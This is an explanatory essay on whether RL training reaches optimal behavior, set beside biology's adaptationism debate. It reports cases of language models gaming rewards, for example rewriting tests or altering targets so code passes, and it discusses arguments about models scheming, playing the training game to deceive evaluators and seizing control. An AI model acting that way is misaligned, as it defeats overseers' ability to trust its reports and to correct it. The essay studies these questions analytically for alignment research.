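# When AI training is strong enough for predictions based on optimality

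## The argument from what training favors

An optimality-based prediction is a prediction that a trained system or an organism has some trait because the best-scoring one would have it. Researchers make such predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) when they argue that a system will show a certain behavior because training rewards it. Biologists make them about animals when they work out which behavior would leave the most offspring and expect to find it in nature. Both kinds of prediction depend on a search process, training or natural selection, having come close enough to the optimum, the best available solution, which does not always happen.

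### How training changes a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behavior depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and is scored by its loss, a measure of prediction error. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

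Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every parameter, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and each step moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Each training step uses only a small random sample of the text, so its direction is partly noise. The gradient also describes only how small changes to the current parameters would affect the loss. A much better solution may lie far away, beyond a region of worse ones, and the gradient would not indicate it.

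The next stage is post-training, which *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on the subject, divides into supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked examples; preference tuning, where a trained model scores its answers; and reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a unit test scores them. In RL, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward attempts more likely.

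Many developers now run RL by comparing the rewards from a group of attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes one such method, in which the model attempts each question 16 times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one attempt at a coding problem passes the tests and earns 1, while the other fifteen earn 0. The average is 1/16, so the passing attempt gets a relative score of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. The update then makes the passing attempt much more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen pass, every reward equals the average and every relative score is zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues,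 2026) explains that the model learns nothing from such a group.

In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer even when the model would not have come up with it, but in RL on groups the model has to produce that answer itself before training can reinforce it.

### Selection, drift and optimality models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and raise more young, which inherit the long legs, so long legs spread. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Fitness is an organism's expected success at surviving and reproducing, and it plays roughly the same role in evolution as reward does in RL. Lewontin's conditions carry over to RL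 fairly well, since attempts differ, their rewards differ, and the update passes the successful pattern on to the next round. The analogy is loose in one respect, because an RL update changes a single set of parameters that produces all of the model's behavior, whereas selection changes how many individuals carry each trait.

Traits also become common or rare through the luck of finite sampling, rather than because of any advantage. Biologists call this drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing colored balls from an urn. If half the balls are red, a draw of ten will split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time, but a draw of a thousand will almost never be that uneven. Small populations therefore drift more, and can easily lose a trait that has a slight advantage.

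An optimality model leaves out drift. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik (2008) describes the method. The modeler lists the possible values of a trait, writes a fitness function that relates each value to success in the present environment, and calculates which value would predominate if selection had enough time. For example, a bumblebee feeds by moving up a foxglove, whose flowers hold less nectar toward the top. The bee gains energy at each flower and spends energy and time on flying and probing. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* recounts that Best and Bierzychudek modeled a bee that maximizes its net rate of energy gain and predicted that it should leave after the fourth flower position. Large changes to the measured inputs moved the prediction only to the fifth. More generally, the marginal value theorem predicts that an animal should leave a patch of food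 when its rate of return there falls to the average for the environment. *Optimal diving* applies the theorem to animals that feed underwater.

A calculation like this shows what a perfectly selected bee would do. The claim that actual bees do the same is more ambitious. Potochnik calls it the "strong use" of a model, and it requires that the fitness function and the list of possible traits be accurate, that enough time have passed, and that selection be the only important influence on the outcome. Biologists known as adaptationists and pluralists have long disagreed about how often real traits meet these conditions.

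### The five premises

The argument about AI has the same structure, and its defenders and critics in AI alignment disagree mostly about how much of it they are entitled to assume. Let X be any trait of a model, such as a habit, a skill or a goal.

1. X scores higher in training than the rivals under comparison.
2. X's advantage is large enough to outweigh the noise in training.
3. X is within reach, so that training can act on it.
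4. Training lasts long enough for the advantage to take effect.
5. No available rival without X scores as well.

Therefore the trained system has X.

"Training favors X" usually means premise 1. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a recent essay, shows how to establish this premise using an imagined coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model acting as grader. For each candidate motivation, the essay considers what a model with that motivation would do and how much reward this would bring. A model motivated only to pass correct tests would earn less than the maximum, because some tests contain errors and a model that passed those too would earn more. If X would not earn more reward than the alternatives, the rest of the argument does not apply. But this comparison only ranks the candidates, and the essay says that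 AIs "are unlikely to be trained to optimal behavior."

Premise 2 fails when the advantage is real but small. For example, one way of writing a program might pass 51% of the time and another 50%, with eight attempts of each in a group of 16. The better method passes more often in about 42% of groups. The worse method passes more often in about 39%, and the update then pushes toward the worse method. The rest are ties. Over enough groups the difference adds up, but a short run could end with almost any mix of the two methods.

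For premise 3, Potochnik has the example of the kangaroo. Improvements to its leaping are likely to evolve. Suppose that running on two legs would be better still. Kangaroos would almost certainly not evolve it, because the first changes toward running would make them worse at getting about, and selection would remove those changes before any kangaroo ran. In RL the corresponding quantity is reach: the probability that the system, as it now is, produces a given behavior and succeeds with it. At a reach of zero, the size of the reward on offer makes no difference. (A behavior can still appear without being rewarded itself, if it comes along with some related skill that training does reinforce.)

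Premise 4 concerns time, because a reachable trait with a solid advantage may still not have had long enough to spread. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 carries a trait that lets it leave 1% more descendants per generation, in a population large enough for drift to be negligible. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, so the trait needs about 930 generations to reach half the population. At a 10% advantage it needs about 97. Someone who checked at generation 50 would find the trait rare in both cases and could wrongly conclude that it had no advantage.

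Premise 1 compares X with the rivals somebody thought of, and premise 5 extends the comparison to every rival that training could have produced. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several quite different motivations that tie for the top score. One is reward-seeking, choosing actions because they are expected to earn reward from the training process. Another is scheming, performing well in training to gain influence later for some other goal. A patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the same behavior can score just as high. When training scores only behavior, all of these get the same score, so even a perfectly optimized model need not be a reward-seeker or a schemer.

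If any premise is false, the high score is no longer a sufficient reason to expect X. The model may still have X, either because the pretraining text contained a lot of it or by luck.

### A model that could cheat its tests

Suppose developers train a coding model with RL, and some of the tasks are so hard that its honest attempts always fail. The model can see the tests, though, and it could write code meant only to pass them, for instance by returning stored copies of the expected outputs. Such code would pass 90% of the time. At the start of training, the model tries this once in 10,000 attempts.

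The situation is realistic. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task), found it in all three proprietary coding agents tested. One experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a solution can pass only by hacking or special-casing.

Training overwhelmingly favors test-cheating here in the sense of premise 1, by 90% to zero. Once a group contains a successful cheat, the advantage is also far too large for noise to hide, so premise 2 is not a problem. Therefore, a model with the highest possible score on these tasks would cheat on them, and any group containing a successful cheat makes cheating more likely.

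Whether the finished model cheats depends on how many such groups occur. Its initial reach is 0.9 × 1/10,000, or 9 in 100,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the attempts as independent and derives the chance that a group of G attempts, each succeeding with probability p, contains both a success and a failure:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is close to G × p when p is small.

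For groups of 16 this comes to about 0.0014, or one group in 700. The main RL run in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which makes 332,800 groups. If every question in a run of that length were one of the impossible tasks, about 480 groups would contain a successful cheat even if cheating never became more common. If the impossible tasks made up 1% of the questions, the number would be about five. At one question in a thousand it would be about 0.5, and most likely no cheat would ever earn a reward, even though the reward for cheating is identical in all three cases. Early successes would also raise the reach for later groups, so the real counts could be well above these, but only in runs where a first success occurs.

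*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that hits a target, and could edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed, so a model could always get it by cheating. Of eight models trained directly with RL, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% were cheats, and repeated the RL. Two of those models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

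So training favored cheating for every model in the study, but this was a poor guide to which of them would cheat. The comparison with the imagined coding model is imperfect, because honest attempts at these puzzles often succeeded, so cheating had a smaller advantage. The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from RL alone, changed the target number to one it could hit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after the fine-tuning, almost always rewrote the test so that any answer passed. Since both methods passed, correctly predicting that a model would cheat would not have been enough to predict how.

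### Nearness to the optimum and behavior in new situations

How close training brought a model to the optimum is a separate question from how the model will behave in situations that training did not include, though people often conflate the two. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates them using the idea of slack, the room that training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that pursues gold things in general scores exactly as well as one that pursues coins, however little slack there is. The two behave differently only when they encounter another gold object, such as a gold cupcake. Slack matters for models that collect fewer coins than they could because they sometimes chase red things or waste time thinking.

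The coding model raises both questions. If it ends up cheating on every impossible task, which is the optimum, it may have learned either to satisfy whatever tests it can see or to special-case only after honest approaches fail. Users with solvable problems would notice the difference, but further training on the impossible tasks alone would not settle which of the two it learned. If cheating never took hold in training, a forecast of how the optimal cheater would generalize would be about a model that training did not produce.

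The subject here is how close training comes to the optimum. New situations matter mainly through premise 5, where tied solutions leave the outcome undetermined. Carlsmith guessed that pretraining leaves less slack than RL fine-tuning, and that developers could probably reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

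## The dispute over this argument in AI alignment

In AI alignment, arguments about what training favors are mostly about one kind of trait, a tendency to deceive or manipulate the people who give the reward. This is harder to define than cheating on a test, and some of the disagreement is about whether the trait is a behavior or the motive behind it.

### Reasoning from what scores best

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains one very capable model by RL on many kinds of computer work, with much of the reward coming from human evaluators. The company works hard to make the model behave well in everyday use but takes no special precautions against it seizing power. Cotra assumes that the model plans well, and expects it to understand that it is being trained, what its evaluators believe and where they go wrong.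 Such a model would come to "play the training game", making its behavior look as good as possible and knowingly going against the evaluators' intentions whenever that earned more reward.

The argument compares training-gaming with being honest and obedient at all times. A competent training-gamer can copy the honest policy wherever honesty is rewarded and act differently wherever the evaluators reward a mistake. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward by keeping quiet if it discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun. Honesty could get as much reward as training-gaming only if no such situation came up in training. Better evaluators and trick scenarios would remove many of these situations, but Cotra expects some to remain because the model will know things that its evaluators do not.

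That makes a good case for premise 1. The objections that Cotra discusses concern the later premises. One is that honesty may be simpler for a network to learn than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Another is that a model not yet skilled enough to deceive successfully may learn an aversion to deception and keep it, just as most children who learn not to steal don't steal as adults. Cotra replies to the first that simplicity might decide between policies that earn nearly equal reward, but that honesty would earn significantly less. Cotra replies to the second that a pretrained model, unlike a child, has been trained on a great deal of text about machine learning and might adopt the policy of maximizing reward almost at once. Gradient descent may well fall short of the optimum, but Cotra doubts that it will do so "in the particular ways that would be most convenient to us."

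A run of successful predictions would change Cotra's mind. For example, researchers might show that a pretrained model recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever expects a departure from the optimum, and arbitrary departures like the purple objects make that burden look heavier than it is. When training falls short of the optimum, the direction of the shortfall is often predictable, because a model that never tries the better behavior stays close to what it did before. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on number puzzles kept doing arithmetic even though cheating would always have been rewarded. Whether such a shortfall is convenient depends on how the model behaved at the start.

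A commenter on the essay challenged Cotra on premise 2, arguing that a model already has habits that please the evaluators by the time it understands its training, so the gradient toward valuing reward for its own sake should be very weak. Cotra replied that in nearly every complex episode a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward, for example by playing to an evaluator's political biases or covering up small flaws. The commenter found this convincing but asked whether a model might learn each such trick separately. It well might, because an update strengthens whatever produced the flattering answer, which could be a narrow habit of flattery.

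Cotra's conclusion at least partly allows for this. When asked why a model would value reward as an end in itself, Cotra said that the claim was only about behavior and that many different motives could lead a model to play the training game. Cotra also argues in the essay that most of those motives would lead a sufficiently powerful model to take control.

### Whether the route matters

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) begins with models that get the same score in training. A schemer (Hubinger's term is a deceptively aligned model) behaves in training exactly like a model with the goals its developers intended. Which of them training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. For example, a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another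 could rely on color or on shape, and both work perfectly. When researchers swap the colors, they find that the network relied on color.

Nobody understands these biases well, so Hubinger makes the argument twice, once assuming very high path dependence and once assuming very low. Path dependence is the degree to which the result of training depends on the route taken and not only on which solution scores best.

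Path dependence is high when similar training runs can end in very different models, and low when they end in essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes copies of the language model BERT that performed very differently on other tasks after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. The evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic makes no useful progress for a very long time and then learns the exact rule. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. The grokking example calls for some caution, though, because it took very long training and, according to an exchange in the talk's footnotes, did not happen without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

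In the high-path-dependence case, the model first learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as moving right because the coin is usually there. It also learns about the world, until its knowledge of what the developers want is more accurate than its stand-ins. Training could then change the model's goals in three ways. It could correct the stand-ins one by one, with diminishing returns. It could replace them with a general aim of doing whatever the developers want, but that aim would have to point at exactly the right thing, and it may not, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human. Or it could turn a stand-in into a long-term goal. A model with the goal of collecting gold coins forever has a reason to perform well now, so that it is still around to collect them later, and it can immediately use everything it has learned about the training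 process. Hubinger considers this third change the shortest route to a high score.

In the low-path-dependence case, the intermediate steps of training don't affect the result, and the simplicity of the finished model matters most. An aligned model has to encode a complicated human goal, or at least a reliable pointer to it. A schemer can have any simple long-term goal and work out the required behavior as it goes. This extra reasoning makes the schemer slower, but Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed, so he concludes that scheming is the default in both cases.

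Hubinger uses "path dependence" in a narrower sense than the name suggests. According to a footnote, the model's behavior on the training data converges whether path dependence is high or low, and the path training takes affects only the underlying algorithm and how it generalizes. Even the high-path-dependence case therefore assumes that training reached the top score. Yet Hubinger also cites as evidence that runs with identical RL setups sometimes learn the task and sometimes learn almost nothing, which means their behavior did not converge. A model that never discovers a cheat that would raise its score is path-dependent in this stronger sense, which the argument leaves out.

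In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, part of the *Scheming AIs* report, Carlsmith considers when the path of training would stop affecting which kind of model results. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the noisy form of gradient descent used in practice.) If SGD favors one kind of model and can reach it from any starting point, enough training will produce that kind regardless of the order of events. Training might turn an early schemer into a reward-seeker, because reward-seekers skip the schemer's extra reasoning. The reverse could happen if having simpler goals mattered more than avoiding that reasoning. Carlsmith then sets this possibility aside and observes that discussions of scheming often assume instead that a schemer appears early and keeps training from replacing it.

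That remark depends heavily on the words "enough training." In the earlier bacteria example, cutting the advantage from 1% to 0.1% would raise the wait from about 930 generations to about 9,200. Similarly, a slight bias in SGD toward one kind of solution could decide the outcome of an endless training run but have no visible effect on an actual one.

Carlsmith also doubts that SGD could make the change Hubinger describes, because each small step toward the new goal would have to increase reward. Going from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins forever" looks like a jump, and it is not clear that caring about a slightly longer period would earn slightly more reward. Carlsmith does not consider this decisive, because a network has so many parameters that a smooth route may exist even if nobody can picture it. But if it does, SGD could also easily reach other goals. A model that has learned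 to collect round gold things in each episode needs only a small correction to collect gold coins in each episode, which is what the developers wanted.

### Wolves with sniper rifles

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to this whole style of argument. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not they involve wanting reward, and summarized this in 2022 with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target." *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* borrows Turner's example of an AI that reaches for trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the link between detecting trash and reaching for it, even if the AI never thinks about reward.

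Turner has also asked what it means to say that training "selects for" something. He objects that arguments about AI often go from "training selects for reward" to strong conclusions about motives without saying how strong the selection is, how it works, how large the network is or how long training lasts. A gunsmith who knows the basics of natural selection but little about animals could make a similar mistake. Wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, so the gunsmith might conclude that wolves will develop sniper rifles given enough time. The gunsmith is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle, and one has to know some biology to see this.

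A second example concerns AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. Suppose some sequence of 300 precise actions would trigger a glitch worth a million points of reward. A reward-maximizing player would use it every time. But training can reinforce only what the agent has done, and an agent with even a 90% chance of choosing each action correctly would complete the sequence about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

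Unlimited training would not necessarily help either. Turner suggests that as an agent settles into strategies that already work, its chance of finding the glitch may fall exponentially. If, for illustration, the chance started at one in a million per attempt and halved every thousand attempts, the chances over infinitely many attempts would add up to only about 0.0014, so the agent would most likely never find the glitch. Carlsmith's remark about enough training does not apply to such a case, because SGD has no way to reach the favored model.

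The comparison with wolves is weaker for a language model that knows what reward is, because a wolf cannot conceive of a rifle. Carlsmith notes that a model which understands its situation already has the concepts it needs to represent any of the goals in question, whereas humans had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their evolutionary history. Cotra relies on the same difference in arguing that a model able to work out which action would earn the most reward is likely to come under pressure to take it. Turner replied to Cotra that ability is not enough. A model that knows how to get more reward still has to try the behavior. Neuroscientists, for example, know that stimulating the brain can produce intense reward, but they don't wire up their own heads.

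Turner concedes that if a trait already varies among the candidates, and the selection process can act on that variation, one does not need to know the mechanism, because the variation shows that one exists. For example, a developer who samples a thousand attempts and finds three successful cheats has shown that training could select for cheating. But training acts only on behavior that appears during training. Someone hiring a dog-sitter can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, which helps a little if such people also steal when alone, but cannot directly select for good behavior in an empty house. Similarly, variation in what a model would do with real power is harder to observe than variation in test-cheating.

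In the same discussion, Turner estimated about a 60% chance that agents end up caring about reward at least somewhat, and roughly a 2–5% chance that they base their decisions mainly on something close to reward.

Hubinger has replied that training clearly does put pressure on models to perform well. Hubinger thinks the right procedure is to fix performance at the level expected of powerful future models, then ask which kind of model reaches that level most easily. Turner thought this more reasonable than most arguments from low loss. It also doesn't require an optimal model, since a model can be extremely capable and still miss plenty of reward. But anyone who uses this argument to predict schemers then has to show that a schemer is an easy way to reach that particular level, which can't be shown by comparing models that score perfectly.

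### Fitness combined with a prior

In the December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen tries to keep what is useful in the argument from selection without assuming that training reaches an optimum. Mallen analyzes cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside the model that influence its actions. Patterns gain influence when the behavior they cause leads training to strengthen them. Mallen proposes estimating a motivation's fitness by drawing a causal diagram from the model's actions, through passed tests and reward, to influence on the deployed model, and then asking how much acting on that motivation would help it survive.

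Three families of motivation tie for the top score: schemers, patchworks of narrower drives (both described earlier), and what Mallen calls fitness-seekers. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, pursue selection itself or a close cause of it.

The tie is only approximate under more realistic assumptions. Developers can run an "honest test", which truthfully offers the model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, which reveals its motive to the developers. A schemer would be more careful, but might give itself away by mistaking a trap for a real opportunity. A patchwork of drives does badly in a new environment where none of its drives are suitable, so varied training tends to select against it.

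The motivation developers intended is usually not among those that score highest, because real reward signals contain mistakes. Mallen gives several reasons why it could survive training anyway. Many current models probably finish RL without trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behavior. A few unintended drives could take over only where good intentions would lose reward, leaving those intentions in place elsewhere. Developers can also change the training instructions to permit what the reward encourages, so the model doesn't have to disobey to score well. Finally, training might change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. For example, a well-meaning model that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer may come to believe that its developers wanted the answer hard-coded.

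So fitness is "a crucial but not overriding factor." Mallen compares the calculation to Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how strongly the evidence supports that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one, giving the posterior. A prediction about a trained model should be drawn from the posterior, rather than simply being the hypothesis that the evidence supports most strongly.

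Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the prior is 90% for the intended motivation, 9% for a rough patchwork and 1% for reward-seeking, and that RL multiplies their weights by 1, 5 and 20. The posterior is then about 58%, 29% and 13%, so reward-seeking is still the least likely outcome even though it gained the most. If training applies the same multipliers again, the posterior becomes about 13%, 31% and 56%, and reward-seeking, the optimality-based prediction, is now the most likely outcome. A motivation with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how much training there is.

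This seems the most sensible way to put the question, but it moves much of the difficulty into the prior. Mallen's prior covers everything other than selection on behavior, including imitation learned in pretraining, simplicity, speed and the number of goals that would lead to scheming. Like Turner, one commenter asked for a mechanism, objecting that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Mallen also admits that the method would not help much if each update depended heavily on the ones before it. For example, a model punished early for a crude cheat might never try a subtle version that would have been rewarded.

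The follow-ups in 2026 further weaken the link between high scores and any particular motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January, says that which of the three families emerges, if any does, depends on the prior, and calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. It also distinguishes several types of fitness-seeker, including reward-seekers, which want reward for the whole episode, and a type that wants only the reward credited to its current action. These two behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models. In May, Mallen added that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, a model's own thinking about what it wants, which might be the main source of AI motivations.

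### Where each author stands on the premises

Participants in the dispute disagree partly because they have different traits in mind. None of them estimates how long training would have to run for the favored trait to prevail.

| Author | Trait X | 1. Scores higher | 2. Outweighs noise | 3. Within reach | 4. Enough training | 5. No equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Playing the training game | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, if the model understands its training | Leaves mostly unstated | Accepts for the behavior, not for any one motive |
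| Hubinger | Scheming | Accepts against imperfect stand-ins, but not against aligned models | Leaves unstated | Accepts | Assumes | Rejects; relies on inductive bias |
| Carlsmith | Scheming | Accepts against imperfect stand-ins | Leaves unstated | Doubts | Leaves open | Rejects |
| Turner | Pursuing reward | Often grants | Doubts | Doubts | Doubts | Rejects |
| Mallen | Any of the three fittest families | Accepts where the reward is flawed | Leaves unstated | Doubts for some cheats | Doubts | Rejects; the three roughly tie |

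## The dispute over optimal traits in biology

Biologists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how much of an organism natural selection can explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, by the 1970s ecologists were explaining many traits, such as how animals divide their effort between sons and daughters, as the best available. Critics accepted that selection had affected these traits, but objected that biologists were calling them optimal on evidence that supported only a much weaker claim. The debate produced fairly exact standards for claiming that a trait is optimal.

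### Spandrels and adaptive stories

The best-known attack is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). It opens with St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way has tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, between the arches. The mosaics in the cathedral's four spandrels fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the same mistake about traits, like Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

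They describe a routine in which a biologist divides an organism into traits and explains each one as the best design for its function. If a trait turns out to be less than ideal, the biologist calls it a compromise among competing demands, so the organism as a whole still counts as optimal. This excludes the possibility that a trait is a by-product. For example, among adults of one warm-blooded species, brain size rises with roughly the 0.2 to 0.4 power of body size, so an animal twice as heavy has a brain about 15–32% larger. Gould had proposed an adaptive explanation for this relationship. But when experimenters selected mice for body size alone, brain size scaled with the 0.35 power of body size, which shows that the relationship can arise without being selected for.

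Showing that RL favored a habit, and did not just produce it as a by-product, would likewise require evidence that reward depended on the habit itself.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that adaptive explanations were too easy to replace. The biologist David Barash had placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterward. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates the first time, but much less the later times. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while it can still cost them offspring. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognized the dummy, and that showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished the two explanations. When other researchers did a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males never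 attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, which would make the opposite result adaptive too.

Predictions about scheming can go wrong in this way. If a model is called a schemer when it deceives its developers and a hidden schemer when it behaves well, no result can be evidence against the prediction. Anyone who makes such a prediction has to say beforehand which results would count against it.

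Gould and Lewontin listed several alternatives to adaptation, some of which match premises of the argument about AI. Drift can remove a useful trait, as in premise 2. Related populations can also solve the same problem differently, as in premise 5. For example, *Cerion* land snails on windy coasts have white, thick, squat shells, but these shells develop through 12 different combinations of growth patterns. Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking why each island's combination was the best one.

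### What optimality models are for

John Maynard Smith, who did much to bring optimality models into biology, had defended them a year earlier on more modest grounds. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) recounts that he denied that the method requires nature to optimize, but accepted that it would be useless if organisms were not well adapted. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith took the same position in 1990. They held that a model tests the biologist's assumptions about which options an animal has and how much it gains from each. If bumblebees left a foxglove after the second flower instead of the fourth, the modeler might suspect that the model overestimated the time or energy needed to fly to the next plant, but would not be testing the assumption that bees are optimal.

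This is a reasonable way to learn about bees, but a modeler who revises the costs until the prediction fits cannot cite the fit as evidence that bees are optimal without independent measurements of those costs.

Potochnik thinks that biologists seldom intend the strong use of a model. A common alternative is the weak use, in which they claim only that the model correctly represents the part that selection played. Godfrey-Smith makes a related distinction between three kinds of adaptationism, none of which implies another. Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection alone is enough to predict most evolutionary outcomes. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to look for good design first, because even a failed prediction may give a clue to what else influenced the trait. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that apparent design is biology's most important problem and that selection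 is the solution, however rare selection may be.

In AI, working out which policy would earn the most reward can likewise be a good starting point, even for someone who doubts that training will find that policy. But it is a problem if people then treat a calculation meant as a research method as a prediction of what training will produce.

### Present, important or sufficient

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed to settle the empirical question by testing. They separated three claims about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

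- **Present:** natural selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- **Important:** natural selection was an important cause of it.
- **Sufficient:** natural selection is enough to explain it, and the trait is locally optimal.

Selection can be present without being important if the advantage is so small, relative to the size of the population, that drift swamps it. A prediction that left selection out would then be just as accurate. Orzack and Sober test whether selection is sufficient with what they call a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. Selection is sufficient if adding those factors could not significantly improve the predictions. A trait is locally optimal if it beats the alternatives open to an organism that otherwise stays the same, so an elephant's legs can be locally optimal even if flying would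 be a better way to escape predators.

An optimality model is a censored model, so it has to predict numbers. Suppose one predicts that a wasp should produce 20% sons, and the wasps actually produce 40%. Daughters outnumber sons, as predicted, which suggests that selection was important, but the wasps produce too many sons to be optimal by this model. Most published tests checked only the direction of the prediction. Where researchers did compare numbers, they often judged the fit by eye. Orzack and Sober quote one book's claim that a set of wasp data met the predictions "with incredible precision" and another author's remark that the same data showed "a great deal of scatter." They wanted researchers to use explicit statistical criteria, such as whether the 95% confidence interval around the average includes the predicted value.

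For them, a population average that matches the prediction exactly is not enough to show that the individuals are optimal. Suppose a model predicts that each animal should choose option A 60% of the time and option B the rest. A population could match that average because every animal chooses A 60% of the time, or because 60% of the animals always choose A and the others always choose B. The individuals are optimal only in the first case. Researchers therefore have to measure the same individuals repeatedly and check that they all fit the prediction equally well.

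Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests and found only two sets of studies with the necessary data. One concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dig a nest or enter one dug by another female. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction, and individual females did not differ significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober accepted the behavior as optimal there, although the same model failed in Michigan. The New Hampshire result is uncertain because a female makes only about a dozen of these decisions in her life. An estimate of her personal rate therefore has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, and moderate differences between females would be hard to detect. Orzack and Sober warn that too few measurements make a population look more uniform than it is.

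The other set covered 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, each descended from a single female. The models predicted how a mother should adjust her proportion of sons in three situations, such as when other females are laying eggs nearby. In most strains, mothers adjusted the proportion in the predicted direction. No strain matched the predicted values, and the strains differed in how far off they were. Selection was evidently important in these wasps, but not sufficient to explain their sex ratios.

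The experiment by Khalifa and colleagues gives a similar result for AI. Two of the eight AI models learned to cheat from RL alone, and the reward was very likely an important cause in those two. But a censored model containing only the reward would have predicted cheating in all eight. An average cheating rate across the eight would have hidden the difference between them.

### Objections to the test

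Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher criticized the proposal in 1996. They argued that the test is biased toward selection, and Godfrey-Smith agrees. If the selection-only model fits the data, the test favors selection even if a drift-only model would fit equally well. Orzack and Sober had written in 1994 that more data are needed when competing explanations succeed equally, but their main statement of the test did not cover such ties. Brandon and Rausher also objected that local optimality and the importance of selection are different claims, so an optimality model is the wrong tool for measuring selection's importance.

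Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing models of similar complexity. A model that includes every evolutionary factor will usually fit better than one with selection alone, because it has more parts to adjust. A fairer test would be whether a simple model of selection does better than an equally simple model of something else, such as history.

This version of the test is easy to apply to AI. A simple rival to the prediction that a model will do whatever earns the most reward is that it will keep doing roughly what it did before RL, only better. In the first round of Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the reward-based rule correctly predicts whether a model would learn to cheat for two of the eight models, and the rival does so for six. This result could easily reverse in a longer run or with models that cheat more often at the outset.

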